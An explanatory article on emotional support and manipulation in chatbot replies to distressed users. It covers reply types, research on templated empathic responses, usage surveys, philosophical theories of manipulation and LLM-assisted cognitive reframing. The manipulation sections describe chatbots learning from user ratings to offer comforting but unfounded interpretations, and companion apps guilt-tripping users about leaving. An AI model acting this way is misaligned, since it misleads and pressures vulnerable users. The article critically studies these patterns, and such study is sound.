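# Emotional Support and Manipulation in Responses from Conversational AI

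## What does a chatbot do when it answers someone in distress?

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on enormous quantities of text. People mostly use them to look things up or get work done, but some also tell them about painful events, such as a breakup or a quarrel with a parent. The chatbot replies with comfort, a retelling of the story, an interpretation of it or advice. This reply can make the person feel better, and it can also change what they believe happened and what they do about it. Whether such influence counts as manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined, which philosophers still dispute.

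Suppose that a user writes:

> My sister skipped my graduation. She said she had to work. I cried in the car. She has never cared about me.

This is the user's account, meaning everything the user says happened, including feelings, interpretations and judgements of other people. Its 22 words contain different kinds of statements.

### The parts of the message

Albert Ellis, the American psychologist who began developing rational emotive behaviour therapy in the 1950s, analysed such stories with the ABC model. A is the activating event, B is the person's belief about it, and C is the emotional and behavioural consequence. Here A is the sister's absence and her explanation that she had to work, B is the belief in the last sentence, "She has never cared about me," and C is the crying.

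Ellis held that a person's emotional reaction (C) depends heavily on their belief about an event (B), although people usually talk as though the event itself (A) caused the reaction: "She didn't come, so I cried." A graduate who believed that the sister had begged her manager for the day off and been refused might have felt let down, perhaps a little sorry for her too, and driven home without crying. Psychologists also call this kind of belief an appraisal, meaning a person's interpretation of what caused an event, what it means and who is to blame.

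The event (A), belief (B) and consequence (C) are harder to separate than this suggests. "Skipped" describes the event but implies a choice, so it already includes some of the belief. "Missed" would have been neutral. The user mentions crying but never names the feeling behind it, which could be grief, humiliation or anger. A belief also doesn't have to be false to count as B. Ellis's therapy aims to dispute irrational beliefs, but "she has never cared about me" might be a fair summary after twenty years of forgotten birthdays.

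How much a chatbot can reasonably take on trust differs between parts of the user's message. The user has high authority over their own feelings, because only they have direct access to them. They have a witness's authority over the events, since they heard the sister's excuse themselves, though witnesses leave things out and misremember. They have low authority over the sister's motives, because they are inferring another person's state of mind while upset. But the user has years of evidence about the sister and the chatbot has only 22 words, so the chatbot has no better claim to know her motives.

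### Five things a reply can do

A restatement retells or summarises the user's account: "Your sister missed your graduation and told you she had to work. You cried in the car, and it seems to you that she has never cared." Therapists call this a reflection. It lets the user check whether the chatbot understood the message and correct it if it didn't. It is also the oldest technique in the field. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords in what people typed and turning their own sentences back to them as questions. Even a plain restatement involves choices, and the one above replaces the user's word "skipped" with "missed" and presents the user's final sentence as an impression.

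Soothing comforts or calms without taking a position on what happened, as in "I'm so sorry. Go easy on yourself tonight." Oliver (2026), in *That Breaks My Heart*, collected more vivid examples by holding twelve conversations with each of four chatbots in October 2025, using the same prompts for all four. When told that a wild parakeet that used to visit the family balcony had vanished, Copilot replied "That breaks my heart". When some long-sought kitchenware turned out to be unavailable, ChatGPT replied "That really hurts" and Copilot replied "That really stings". Oliver points out that these last two replies present an emotional reaction as a truth about the situation. This is harmless when the subject is kitchenware, but saying "what she did was hurtful" about a user's sister already partly judges her.

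Validation goes further than comfort by telling the user that a feeling is understandable given how they see the situation: "If it seemed to you that she didn't care enough to come, it makes sense that you cried." The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a core technique of dialectical behaviour therapy, which she developed for people at high risk of suicide. She defined it as communicating that a person's response makes sense in light of their history or present circumstances, and she described six levels. At the first three, the therapist pays attention, accurately reflects back what the client says, and puts into words what the client has left unsaid. At the fourth and fifth, the therapist explains why the response makes sense, first given the client's past and then the current situation. At the sixth, the therapist drops the professional manner and treats the client as an equal.

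Some of these levels suit a chatbot better than others. A chatbot can say "Many people would cry if a sister missed their graduation" without knowing anything beyond the message. "You must have felt humiliated" is a guess about something the person hasn't said. A therapist can base that guess partly on the client's face, but a chatbot working from text alone can't. Linehan was also clear that therapists should validate only what is valid.

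Endorsement is agreement with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of the people in them, as in "You're right, she has never cared about you. Someone who loved you would have been there." It can have the same tone as validation. One way to tell them apart is to imagine proof that the sister could not have left work. "It makes sense that you cried" would still be reasonable, but "she has never cared about you" would be much harder to justify.

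Reframing offers another interpretation of the same events so that they feel different: "She may have wanted to come and had no way out of the shift. Her absence might have more to do with her job than with you." Psychologists call this cognitive reappraisal, and the standard account of it comes from James Gross, whose process model of 1998 sorts the ways people regulate emotion by the point at which they intervene. The graduate could:

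- stay away from family occasions that are likely to hurt (situation selection);
- ask the sister to join by video (situation modification);
- think about the friends who did come (attentional deployment);
- reconsider what the absence meant (cognitive change, of which reappraisal is the best-known form);
- breathe slowly until the crying stops (response modulation).

Reappraisal changes the meaning of an event. In the ABC model, it works on B in order to change C. It comes too late to prevent the tears in the car, but it can change how the user feels whenever they remember that day. But it adds no evidence, so the kind interpretation of the sister is as much a guess as the harsh one. A chatbot that presents it as true claims knowledge of her that it does not have.

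*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) draws on Gross to separate comforting a person from changing how the person sees the situation. It scores soothing, reframing and endorsement as distinct behaviours in model replies, and counts validation as part of soothing. The example shows why it helps to keep validation and soothing apart, because "it makes sense that you cried" makes a small claim, while "I'm so sorry" makes none.

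### The usual reply

Chatbots have not always answered distress with this much warmth. In *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, Chin, Baek and colleagues sent messages about depressive moods to eight commercial systems. Replika, a companion app, expressed empathy in 28 of its 36 replies. ChatGPT responded with something like search results in 40 of 42, and Amazon's Alexa did much the same. But in Oliver's conversations, ChatGPT told a stranger that a detail about a parakeet "makes my heart ache a little". Companies design chatbots to respond this way, and Oliver quotes Microsoft describing Copilot as "designed to be empathetic and supportive".

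The warm replies are strikingly alike. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) breaks supportive messages down into ten tactics that a reader can mark in the text. Three tactics, paraphrasing, validation and reappraisal, correspond roughly to restatement, validation and reframing. The others are emotional expression ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), empowerment (praise for the person's character or ability to cope), information, advice, self-disclosure, offers of assistance and questions. The list doesn't include endorsement. One of its examples of validation, "You're not overreacting", could be validation or endorsement, since whether someone is overreacting depends on what happened.

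The first study used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, on subjects from romantic relationships to travel. Three models replied to every post, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote a total of 290 replies. Human raters then marked the tactics in the replies phrase by phrase. The second study used 1,000 posts and newer versions of the same models. For human replies, it used the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words under each post, and an LLM marked the tactics.

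With the tactics in order, each reply becomes a string of letters, and the researchers could search for patterns in the strings. The opening pattern they found looks like this:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

A question mark means "at most once", a plus sign means "one or more times", and square brackets mean "any of these, in any order". So the reply may begin with an emotional expression (X). It then alternates paraphrasing and validation (P, V), may add one more emotional expression or some empowerment (E), and continues with advice, information and further paraphrasing (A, I, P). The full template adds two more rounds, each with validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, followed by more advice and information. A reply that stops after an earlier stage also counts as a match.

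A reply of this kind to the graduation message might read: "I'm so sorry to hear that. It sounds like your sister's absence really hurt, and it's understandable that you cried. You should be proud of what you achieved. You could tell her how you felt once things have calmed down. Work schedules can be hard to change at short notice."

| Writer | Replies that fit the template | Share of a fitting reply that it covers |
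|---|---|---|
| People with psychology training (study 1) | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (study 1) | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 (study 1) | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 (study 1) | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit commenters (study 2) | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-4o (study 2) | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 (study 2) | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 (study 2) | 60% | 81% |

The second study matters more because Gueorguieva and colleagues built the template on data from the first and could have fitted it too closely. The template still fit the second study fairly well, with Qwen3 the weakest match. The human figure fell from 40% to 6%, probably because different kinds of people were writing. The first group had studied psychology and were told to give the best empathic response they could. The Reddit commenters wrote on their own initiative, and 68% of them shared something about their own lives, which none of the models in the first study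 did.

In the first study, 500 people rated the replies for empathy on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Other researchers have repeatedly found the same preference for AI replies, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite one review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI. They also cite evidence that people rate a reply as less empathic once they believe an AI wrote it, whether or not one did. They suggest that the template explains the models' success. This is plausible, but the study compared writers rather than templates, so something else about the models' prose could be responsible.

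For the graduate, the most important feature of the template may be that it rarely includes questions. In the first study, GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the user in every reply and validated in 90% of them, but it asked a question in only 6%. A model that replies this way settles on a version of the story before it knows whether the sister had missed things before, or what the user thinks of the excuse. The study may exaggerate this somewhat, because the prompt told each model to act as a peer supporter and write a single reply of 100 to 150 words, which leaves little reason to ask anything. In Oliver's longer conversations, ChatGPT did ask the user follow-up questions, at least when the news was a promotion at work.

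### How many people turn to chatbots for support

Estimates of the share of people who use chatbots for emotional support run from under 3% to about a third, largely because surveys count different people and ask about different things. The most useful figure for a whole adult population comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. One in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support, which is roughly one in five chatbot users, since about half of US adults use chatbots. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* puts the share at 20% among people aged 18 to 29 and 2% among those 65 and over.

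Higher figures usually come from a broader question or a narrower group. The 27% of US adult internet users in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) includes anyone who has had significant emotional or social interactions with an LLM. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have sought emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help from it. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half, which is more worrying than the average because a bad reply could do these users the most damage.

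Enock and Margetts (2026) found in *Large Language Models in the UK* that 31% of people who use LLMs at least weekly use them for personal and emotional support. In their online panel, 93% had tried an LLM, compared with 58% nationally in an Ipsos survey they cite, so their findings describe keen users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate that 8% of all UK adults use AI for emotional purposes in a given week. It also cites Anthropic's finding that only 2.9% of conversations with Claude are emotional.

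*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports the lowest figure. In a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support. Nearly all of these users were also getting help elsewhere, and around two-thirds still wanted more. However, someone who had typed four sentences to a chatbot about a sister and a graduation might well have answered no, because they might not think of that as mental health support.

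## When does influencing a person's feelings count as manipulation?

Suppose that the chatbot answers the graduate like this:

> Your sister wanted to be there. Some shifts are impossible to get out of, and she was probably as upset about it as you were.

The graduate calms down and sends the sister a photo of the ceremony. The reply changed how the graduate felt and then what they did, with no threat and little argument. Philosophers look for manipulation among influences that are neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but most don't think all such influences are manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a job interview is trying to influence the interviewers without threatening them or reasoning with them, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

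The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative. They include charm, exaggeration, nagging, guilt trips, threats to withdraw a friendship and making people doubt their own judgement (often called gaslighting). Another is putting someone in an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. The ten tactics have no obvious feature in common, and each definition philosophers have proposed fits some of them well and others badly. Some manipulation may also be justified, so showing that a tactic is manipulative does not settle whether it is wrong.

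### Bypassing reason

One natural definition of manipulation, as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, is so strict that it excludes nearly everything. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked as well as people imagine, because a hidden message to drink Coke would change what people bought without their thinking about it. But the target of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do, and none of the ten tactics bypasses deliberation completely. The graduate can also think about the chatbot's reply and reject it.

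A looser version counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation, which includes too much. Graphic anti-smoking pictures can put people off cigarettes without telling them anything new, and they are not obviously manipulative. "I'm so sorry" comforts the graduate through warmth alone, without giving them a reason to believe anything, and a definition that makes ordinary condolences manipulative is wrong. One could widen the idea of reasons to include appeals to emotion. This may well be right, but one would still have to say which of those appeals are manipulative, which is roughly what the definition was meant to explain.

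A manipulator can also rely on the victim's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies so that religious voters will conclude he is like them. This works only if the voters draw that inference. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments.

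Some AI researchers still rely on the idea of bypassing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in LLMs. It describes manipulation as often covert, or as using emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get past a person's scrutiny, and gives emotional framing as its example. Anyone who applied that description mechanically to the graduate's conversation would flag the sympathy as manipulation, along with everything else.

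### Hidden influence

Perhaps the most influential account in writing about technology defines manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe it as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how they make them. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Chatbots seem to fit the description well. The graduate can read every word of the reply but can't tell why the model offered this interpretation of the sister rather than a harsher one.

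But plenty of manipulation is obvious. A parent who says "After all I've done for you" isn't hiding the guilt trip, and it often works anyway. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, borrows the example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, for buyers who know what the smell is for. Susser and colleagues respond by suggesting that people who openly guilt-trip others are usually trying to hide it and failing. Once the target notices the influence, it becomes one more thing to take into account. This might be true of the cookies, but it is much less convincing for a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the teenager has no hidden plan and nagging works by being hard to ignore.

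Some hidden influences also seem innocent. A chatbot might write in short, even sentences that calm the graduate without their noticing, and nobody would normally call that manipulation. For Susser and colleagues, a hidden influence is manipulative only if it is also intentional, exploits a vulnerability and acts on a decision. A calming tone that merely helps the graduate to breathe would fail those tests. But the distinction then depends mostly on what counts as exploiting, and hiddenness can't explain how exploiting someone's distress differs from easing it.

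Klenk also objects on moral grounds to the view that manipulation has to be hidden. On that view, exposing manipulation is enough to end it, so some of the burden moves to the victims, who must learn to spot it. A label such as "this reply uses emotional language" could stop a reply from counting as manipulation even if its wording stayed the same.

### Trickery, and feelings that fit the facts

Deception tricks people into false beliefs. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is a broader kind of trickery, which can also target desires and emotions. On his account, a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Werner (2024) explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that, for Noggle, a belief should be true and relevant to the situation, a desire should match what the person thinks they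 have reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to whatever matters most.

This account is the most useful for emotional support because it doesn't treat emotion as a defect in reasoning. Feelings can fit the facts or fail to, much as beliefs can be true or false. Fear fits a real danger, for example, and grief fits a real loss. If a user's partner has threatened them, a reply that increases their alarm might help them see the situation clearly, while a soothing one could leave them less afraid than they should be. The test of a reply is therefore whether it makes the user's feelings fit the facts better or worse. How emotional the reply is doesn't settle this, and neither does whether the user feels better afterwards, since a fitting feeling such as grief can be miserable.

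In the graduate's case, the answer depends on facts missing from the conversation. If the sister begged for the day off, resentment is misplaced and the kind interpretation helps. If she volunteered for the shift, the hurt was fitting and the chatbot has talked the graduate out of it. A safer reply would allow for both possibilities, perhaps by saying the absence hurts whatever the reason and that the reason is worth finding out.

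Reasonable people disagree about which feelings fit a situation, such as whether a slight calls for anger or just annoyance. Noggle therefore judges manipulation by the influencer's own standards, just as whether someone is lying depends on whether they believe what they say. If a friend sincerely thinks that the sister meant well and says so, the friend isn't manipulating the graduate, even if the sister was in fact at the beach.

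This seems right, but it has strange consequences when someone's standards are unusual. Werner imagines Egon, who honestly believes that other people's feelings are ideal when they serve Egon's interests. On Noggle's account, Egon can lie to people, flatter them and frighten them without ever manipulating them. A company that sincerely believed lonely people were best off attached to its app would not be manipulating them either. For this reason, some philosophers prefer objective standards, which make Egon a manipulator but risk making the honest friend one too.

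### Pressure

Nagging and emotional blackmail don't fit the trickery account well, because they needn't involve anything false or unfitting. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, describes a husband who cooks horribly and tells his wife to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. He is pressuring her by threatening a bad consequence if she refuses, not trying to give her a mistaken belief about the food.

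Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King treated pressure of this kind as manipulation in their 1986 book on informed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their example of a patient who takes a drug without being sure it is the best course, because the doctor has made clear that he would be upset by a refusal. The patient could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but refusing would be awkward. Comforting replies can work the same way. "She'd be heartbroken to know you were angry with her" makes the graduate's anger seem hurtful, and a companion app that expresses sadness when users log off makes leaving seem hurtful too.

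Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, though. Iago ruins Othello by insinuation, without threatening him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so the obvious compromise is to define manipulation as trickery or pressure. AI researchers often go further and work from lists of strategies. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in LLMs, sorts 15 strategies into three groups. The emotional group includes gaining trust by catering to the user excessively, raising anxiety through false pressure and inducing dependence. A list is convenient for testing models, but it doesn't explain what its items have in common, so it gives little guidance on cases it doesn't include.

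Noggle has since argued that all manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting them to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation has no such common element. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Cohen thinks that influences resemble the clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. He even counts it as manipulation to quiet someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a social occasion goes smoothly, and he sees nothing wrong with that. On this view, much soothing would be manipulative but harmless.

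### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, and Noggle defines it as an attempt. Whether an LLM intends anything is controversial. If it doesn't, then on both accounts a chatbot could give thousands of people false comfort without itself manipulating any of them.

People's intentions can be unclear too. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents are a way of making the relatives feel guilty, which looks like manipulation even though Joan doesn't consciously plan it.

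Klenk's own account, the indifference account, doesn't require bad intentions. It holds that a manipulator wants to have some effect on a person and uses whatever works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) allows a function to count as this aim, so software can have one. For example, the function of YouTube's "watch next" recommendations is to keep people watching, and the choice of video doesn't depend on whether the viewer has any reason to watch it.

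Klenk counts anything as revealing reasons if it helps people to recognise their reasons and so to act, think or feel as those reasons support. A picture or a display of emotion can do this without any argument. A sympathetic reply might help the graduate to notice that they want their sister in their life, which is a reason to call her.

The account suits chatbots because developers train them partly on people's rankings of replies. If people prefer replies that make them feel better, training can favour soothing interpretations whether or not they are well founded, and this can happen without anyone intending it. Klenk describes a close parallel in web design, where a site owner lets software test several versions of a page and automatically adopt the most effective one. That version may contain manipulative tricks that the owner never asked for.

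Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing the system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. For the graduate, a reply with that aim might have been "Do you know whether she tried to swap the shift?" The difference between that and the actual reply, "Your sister wanted to be there", is some evidence of indifference.

The account has problems, several of which Klenk raises himself. He hasn't specified in detail what it takes to reveal reasons. Readers also can't identify indifference from the text alone, since "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary complaint. A worse problem is that everything a language model writes might be manipulative on this account, because a system that predicts text isn't choosing any of it in order to reveal reasons. Klenk agrees that this would be unhelpful, as there is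 plausibly a real boundary between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

Much human comfort doesn't reveal reasons either, such as a parent humming to a crying child. Klenk accepts that parents quite often manipulate young children, and that lovers can manipulate each other legitimately. The word "manipulation" can be used this broadly, but calling something manipulative is then a much weaker criticism.

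The alternative is to look for intent in the developer, which trains the model, or the operator, which builds it into a product and gives it instructions. If an operator instructs a companion app to make users feel guilty about leaving, the operator is manipulating them through the model. This works less well when the behaviour emerges unexpectedly from training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a weaker version, in which a system is manipulative when its designers didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This is probably the best version for assigning blame, because it holds someone responsible without having to settle what goes on inside the model. But it can't replace the other accounts, because designers need to know what manipulation is before they can take care to prevent it.

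The user can't see any of this. Klenk (2025) points out in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that chatbots make it easy to experience their output as though an agent had produced it, even for people who know better. The graduate may take "she was probably as upset about it as you were" as someone's considered opinion of the sister.

### Every reply has to frame events somehow

Someone might object that no chatbot could meet this standard. The chatbot has to write "skipped" or "missed" or some other word, and any choice will influence how the graduate sees the sister. Defenders of nudges, which subtly steer people's choices without forcing them, make a similar argument. A doctor has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. If people can't avoid framing, they argue, doing it deliberately isn't manipulative.

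The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story about a crowded subway car to argue that people aren't entitled to use non-rational influence on purpose just because they can't avoid having some on each other. Jones is on his way to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the same job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse Jones for doing this.

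Gorin describes a medical case that is closer to what a chatbot does. A doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to give up on an expensive treatment that he considers futile. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it. Instead he tells her that 10% don't, which is equally true, and she decides it is too risky. He had to present the figures somehow, but he chose this way because it would dissuade her.

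Deliberate framing is not necessarily suspect. A developer could train a chatbot to use the neutral word "missed" because the user may not know whether the sister had a choice. The chatbot could also have learned to use the same word because people who feel less wronged give higher ratings. Choosing it for the ratings is much more like what the doctor did.

The excuse that an influence was accidental is also weaker for chatbots than for people. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most of the models' supportive replies fit a single template. A slant in such a template pushes many users in the same direction, and the developer can measure and change it.

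### Manipulating people for their own good

Suppose the chatbot's reply was manipulative but did some good. The graduate slept well and is still on speaking terms with the sister. It isn't obvious that the graduate has anything to complain about.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation harms the way a person decides, whatever the outcome. A man who is subtly steered into eating well and exercising becomes healthier, but also "opaque to himself". They accept that a benefit can outweigh this harm, for example when manipulation is the only way to save a life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

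Other philosophers doubt that manipulation always harms autonomy. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. If Irving manipulates her into staying away, he seems to be supporting her own decision. In an example from Gorin, severe depression makes it hard for a patient to decide according to their own considered judgement, and a doctor frames the options so that the patient does.

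Even so, it would have been better to help Tonya without manipulating her. Philosophers who think this way call manipulation pro tanto wrong, which means that there is always a moral reason against it, though other reasons can outweigh it. Massimo Renzo adds that even a kind manipulator imposes a goal on the other person, who should have been free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

These examples are weaker justifications for manipulation by chatbots than they might seem. Irving knows that Tonya had decided to leave and that her partner was abusive. A chatbot usually has only one person's account, and a tactic that keeps one user away from an abuser could keep another away from a decent partner after a bad week. The examples are also most persuasive when honest help has failed. In the graduate's case, a chatbot could easily write "she may have wanted to be there" instead of "she wanted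 to be there", and the graduate would probably still feel somewhat better. Companies may also profit when users come back, so a company's belief that it is manipulating users for their own good deserves some suspicion.

### One reply, several verdicts

To compare the accounts, suppose that the developer trained the model to produce replies that users rate highly. Users like kind interpretations, so the model learned to supply them. Nobody at the company meant to mislead anyone, and the staff believe that relatives usually mean well and that users are right to feel relieved. The model had no information about the sister's shift beyond what the graduate typed.

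| Account | Verdict on "Your sister wanted to be there" | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict) | Not manipulation, because the graduate can think about the claim and reject it | A message that worked without the graduate's noticing it |
| Any non-rational influence | Manipulation, to the extent that warmth made the claim persuasive | Real evidence about the shift |
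| Hidden influence | Not manipulation, because nobody intended it, although the graduate can't see why the model produced this interpretation | A company that covertly and deliberately exploited users' distress |
| Trickery | Not manipulation, because the staff think that the relief is fitting | Staff who thought that users had good reason to stay hurt |
| Pressure | Not manipulation, because disagreeing costs the graduate nothing | "She'd be heartbroken to know you were angry with her" |
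| Indifference | Manipulation, because the ratings explain the reply and the graduate's reasons don't | Training that favoured replies because they help users to assess their situation |
| Designers' lack of care | Manipulation, if the company should have looked for this pattern and didn't | Serious efforts to find and correct it |

A better reply would be "Your sister may have wanted to be there. Did she say whether she tried to get the day off?" It claims no more than the chatbot could know and helps the graduate find out the rest. On the indifference account, however, it is still manipulation if the model learned to write it only because users rate it highly. Critics can take that as a reason to reject the account. Defenders can answer that a model trained this way would go back to "Your sister wanted to be there" as soon as users preferred it.

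## When does reframing help, and when does it override the user's view?

"Your sister may have wanted to be there" is a reframe. Therapists have a standard procedure for arriving at one, called cognitive restructuring, in which a person takes a painful thought, checks it for common errors, looks at the evidence and writes an alternative. The procedure is part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck began developing in the 1960s and which has much in common with Ellis's approach. The chatbot that wrote "Your sister wanted to be there" gave an alternative without first checking the thought for errors or looking at the evidence.

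### The four steps

The graduate would start with the thought that does the damage, the B in Ellis's model: "She has never cared about me."

They would then compare it with a list of thinking traps, or cognitive distortions, which are habits of thought that lead people to misjudge reality. "Never" looks like overgeneralising, and the claim about the sister's feelings looks like mind reading. But these labels describe the form of a thought, and a thought that fits one can still be true. People regularly guess what others feel, and they are often right.

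Whether this guess is right depends on the evidence. The graduate might write down that the sister also missed two birthdays, and that she once drove four hours to help them move house. The chatbot can't take either fact into account unless the graduate mentions it.

Finally, the graduate would write an alternative that fits what they found, such as "She let me down on a day that mattered, and I don't know why yet." This is less bleak than the original thought, but not cheerful. If all the evidence had supported the original thought, the honest result would have been to keep it, perhaps without the "never".

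### Teaching the steps to a language model

Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) ran an early study in this field, *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*. They collected 300 negative thoughts and the situations behind them, and 15 mental health practitioners and clinical psychology students wrote two reframes for each. When a user entered a new thought, the system found the five most similar examples and gave them to GPT-3, now several generations old, to imitate.

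The researchers also defined seven attributes on which reframes differ. Their running example is someone who loses a programming competition and thinks "I'll never become a successful programmer".

- Addressing the thinking trap: "I don't know what the future will bring" answers the prediction.
- Rationality: the evidence supports the reframe, since one lost competition proves little.
- Positivity: "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" has far too much of it.
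- Empathy: the reframe acknowledges the disappointment.
- Actionability: it suggests something to do, such as practising.
- Specificity: it concerns this competition and couldn't apply to any setback whatever.
- Readability: it uses simple language.

Then 2,067 visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US charity, tried the system on their own thoughts. Some of them chose between versions of a reframe that differed in one attribute. They picked the highly empathic version 39.7% of the time and the less empathic one 25.5%, and preferred specific reframes to general ones. They picked very positive reframes less often than less positive ones (29.6% against 38.3%). Other visitors rated a single reframe and found the more rational ones easier to relate to. So people in distress want more than cheering up, although the study recorded only their immediate reactions and no clinical outcomes.

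The way the researchers measured rationality shows what a model can't do alone. GPT-3 wrote reasons for and against each reframe, then reasons behind those reasons, and the system combined them roughly like this:

`strength = P(sound) × strength of reasons for − P(flawed) × strength of reasons against`

The two probabilities reflect how likely GPT-3 is to call the reframe "sound" or "flawed". The scores correlated moderately with experts' judgements (0.45). This method makes sense for a claim about programming competitions, because the relevant facts are common knowledge. For a claim about the graduate's sister, it would mean weighing reasons that the model had made up with almost no information about her.

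### Who does the work

*Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool the same group then built to take users through the procedure. The user types the thought, the situation and the emotion. The model ranks 13 thinking traps by how likely they are, and the user chooses from them. The model then suggests three reframes, which the user can adopt, edit or ignore.

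Letting the user choose the thinking trap matters because the model's first guess was right only 63% of the time in tests. A tool that acted on that guess automatically would have misdiagnosed the rest. In a randomised comparison, negative emotions fell by 24% more among people who could ask for further suggestions than among those who couldn't.

Overall, 68% of the 1,922 users in the main analysis said that their emotion had weakened, 25% reported no change and 8% felt worse. These figures somewhat overstate the tool's benefit. Almost two-thirds of the people who agreed to take part left before the final survey, which is normal for online self-help, and those who found the tool useless were probably more likely to leave.

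Other developers have the model do all the reasoning. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) presents a system in which the model both asks and answers the kind of probing questions a therapist would ask. Training with these questions produced better rewrites than training without them. *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports better results from the older GPT-3.5 with added reasoning steps than from newer models trained to reason. Intermediate steps help models write reframes, but a model that answers its own questions can't bring in facts that only the user knows, such as the missed birthdays.

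### What happened when the steps were hidden

*Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on how reframing feels to users. In the summer of 2024, 28 people each wrote a journal entry about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each entry in the first person, as though the participant had written it.

Between the two versions, the model followed a series of prompts that participants never saw. It listed the thoughts and feelings in the entry, looked for cognitive distortions, challenged the thoughts, replaced them with more balanced ones, acknowledged the feelings and identified the person's values. The last prompt was to make the text "more positive, motivating" while keeping the essence of the original, so the direction of the rewrite was set before the model read the entry.

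In a worked example given to the model, a person can't feel the meaning of their research. The model is supposed to ask whether the research really has no meaning or the present situation is just hard. The example leaves that question unanswered and ends with the person resolving to seek meaningful experiences in daily life while pursuing their professional goals, with no further mention of the research.

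| Step | Mental Health America tool | *Rewriting the Self* |
|---|---|---|
| Find the thought | The user types it | The model extracts it from the journal entry |
| Name the error | The model ranks 13 traps and the user chooses | The model decides |
| Look for evidence | The user describes the situation, but there is no separate step | The model questions the thought and supplies the answer |
| Write an alternative | The user picks, edits or writes one | The model rewrites the whole entry in the user's voice |

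Participants answered the same questions before and after reading the new version:

| Measure | Average change | Share who moved in that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1 to 5) | −0.61 | 61% |
| Emotional intensity (1 to 10) | −1.39 | 75% |
| Positive emotion (1 to 5) | +0.05 | 32% |
| "This text represents my aspired self" (1 to 5) | +0.61 | 54% |
| "This text represents my current self" (1 to 5) | −1.29 | 68% |
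| "I identify this text as my own writing" (1 to 5) | −1.93 | 79% |

The largest change is the least surprising, because participants knew that GPT-4o had written the text. The fall of 1.29 is more informative, because a text can describe a person accurately even if someone else wrote it. Most participants thought GPT-4o's text described them less well than their own had.

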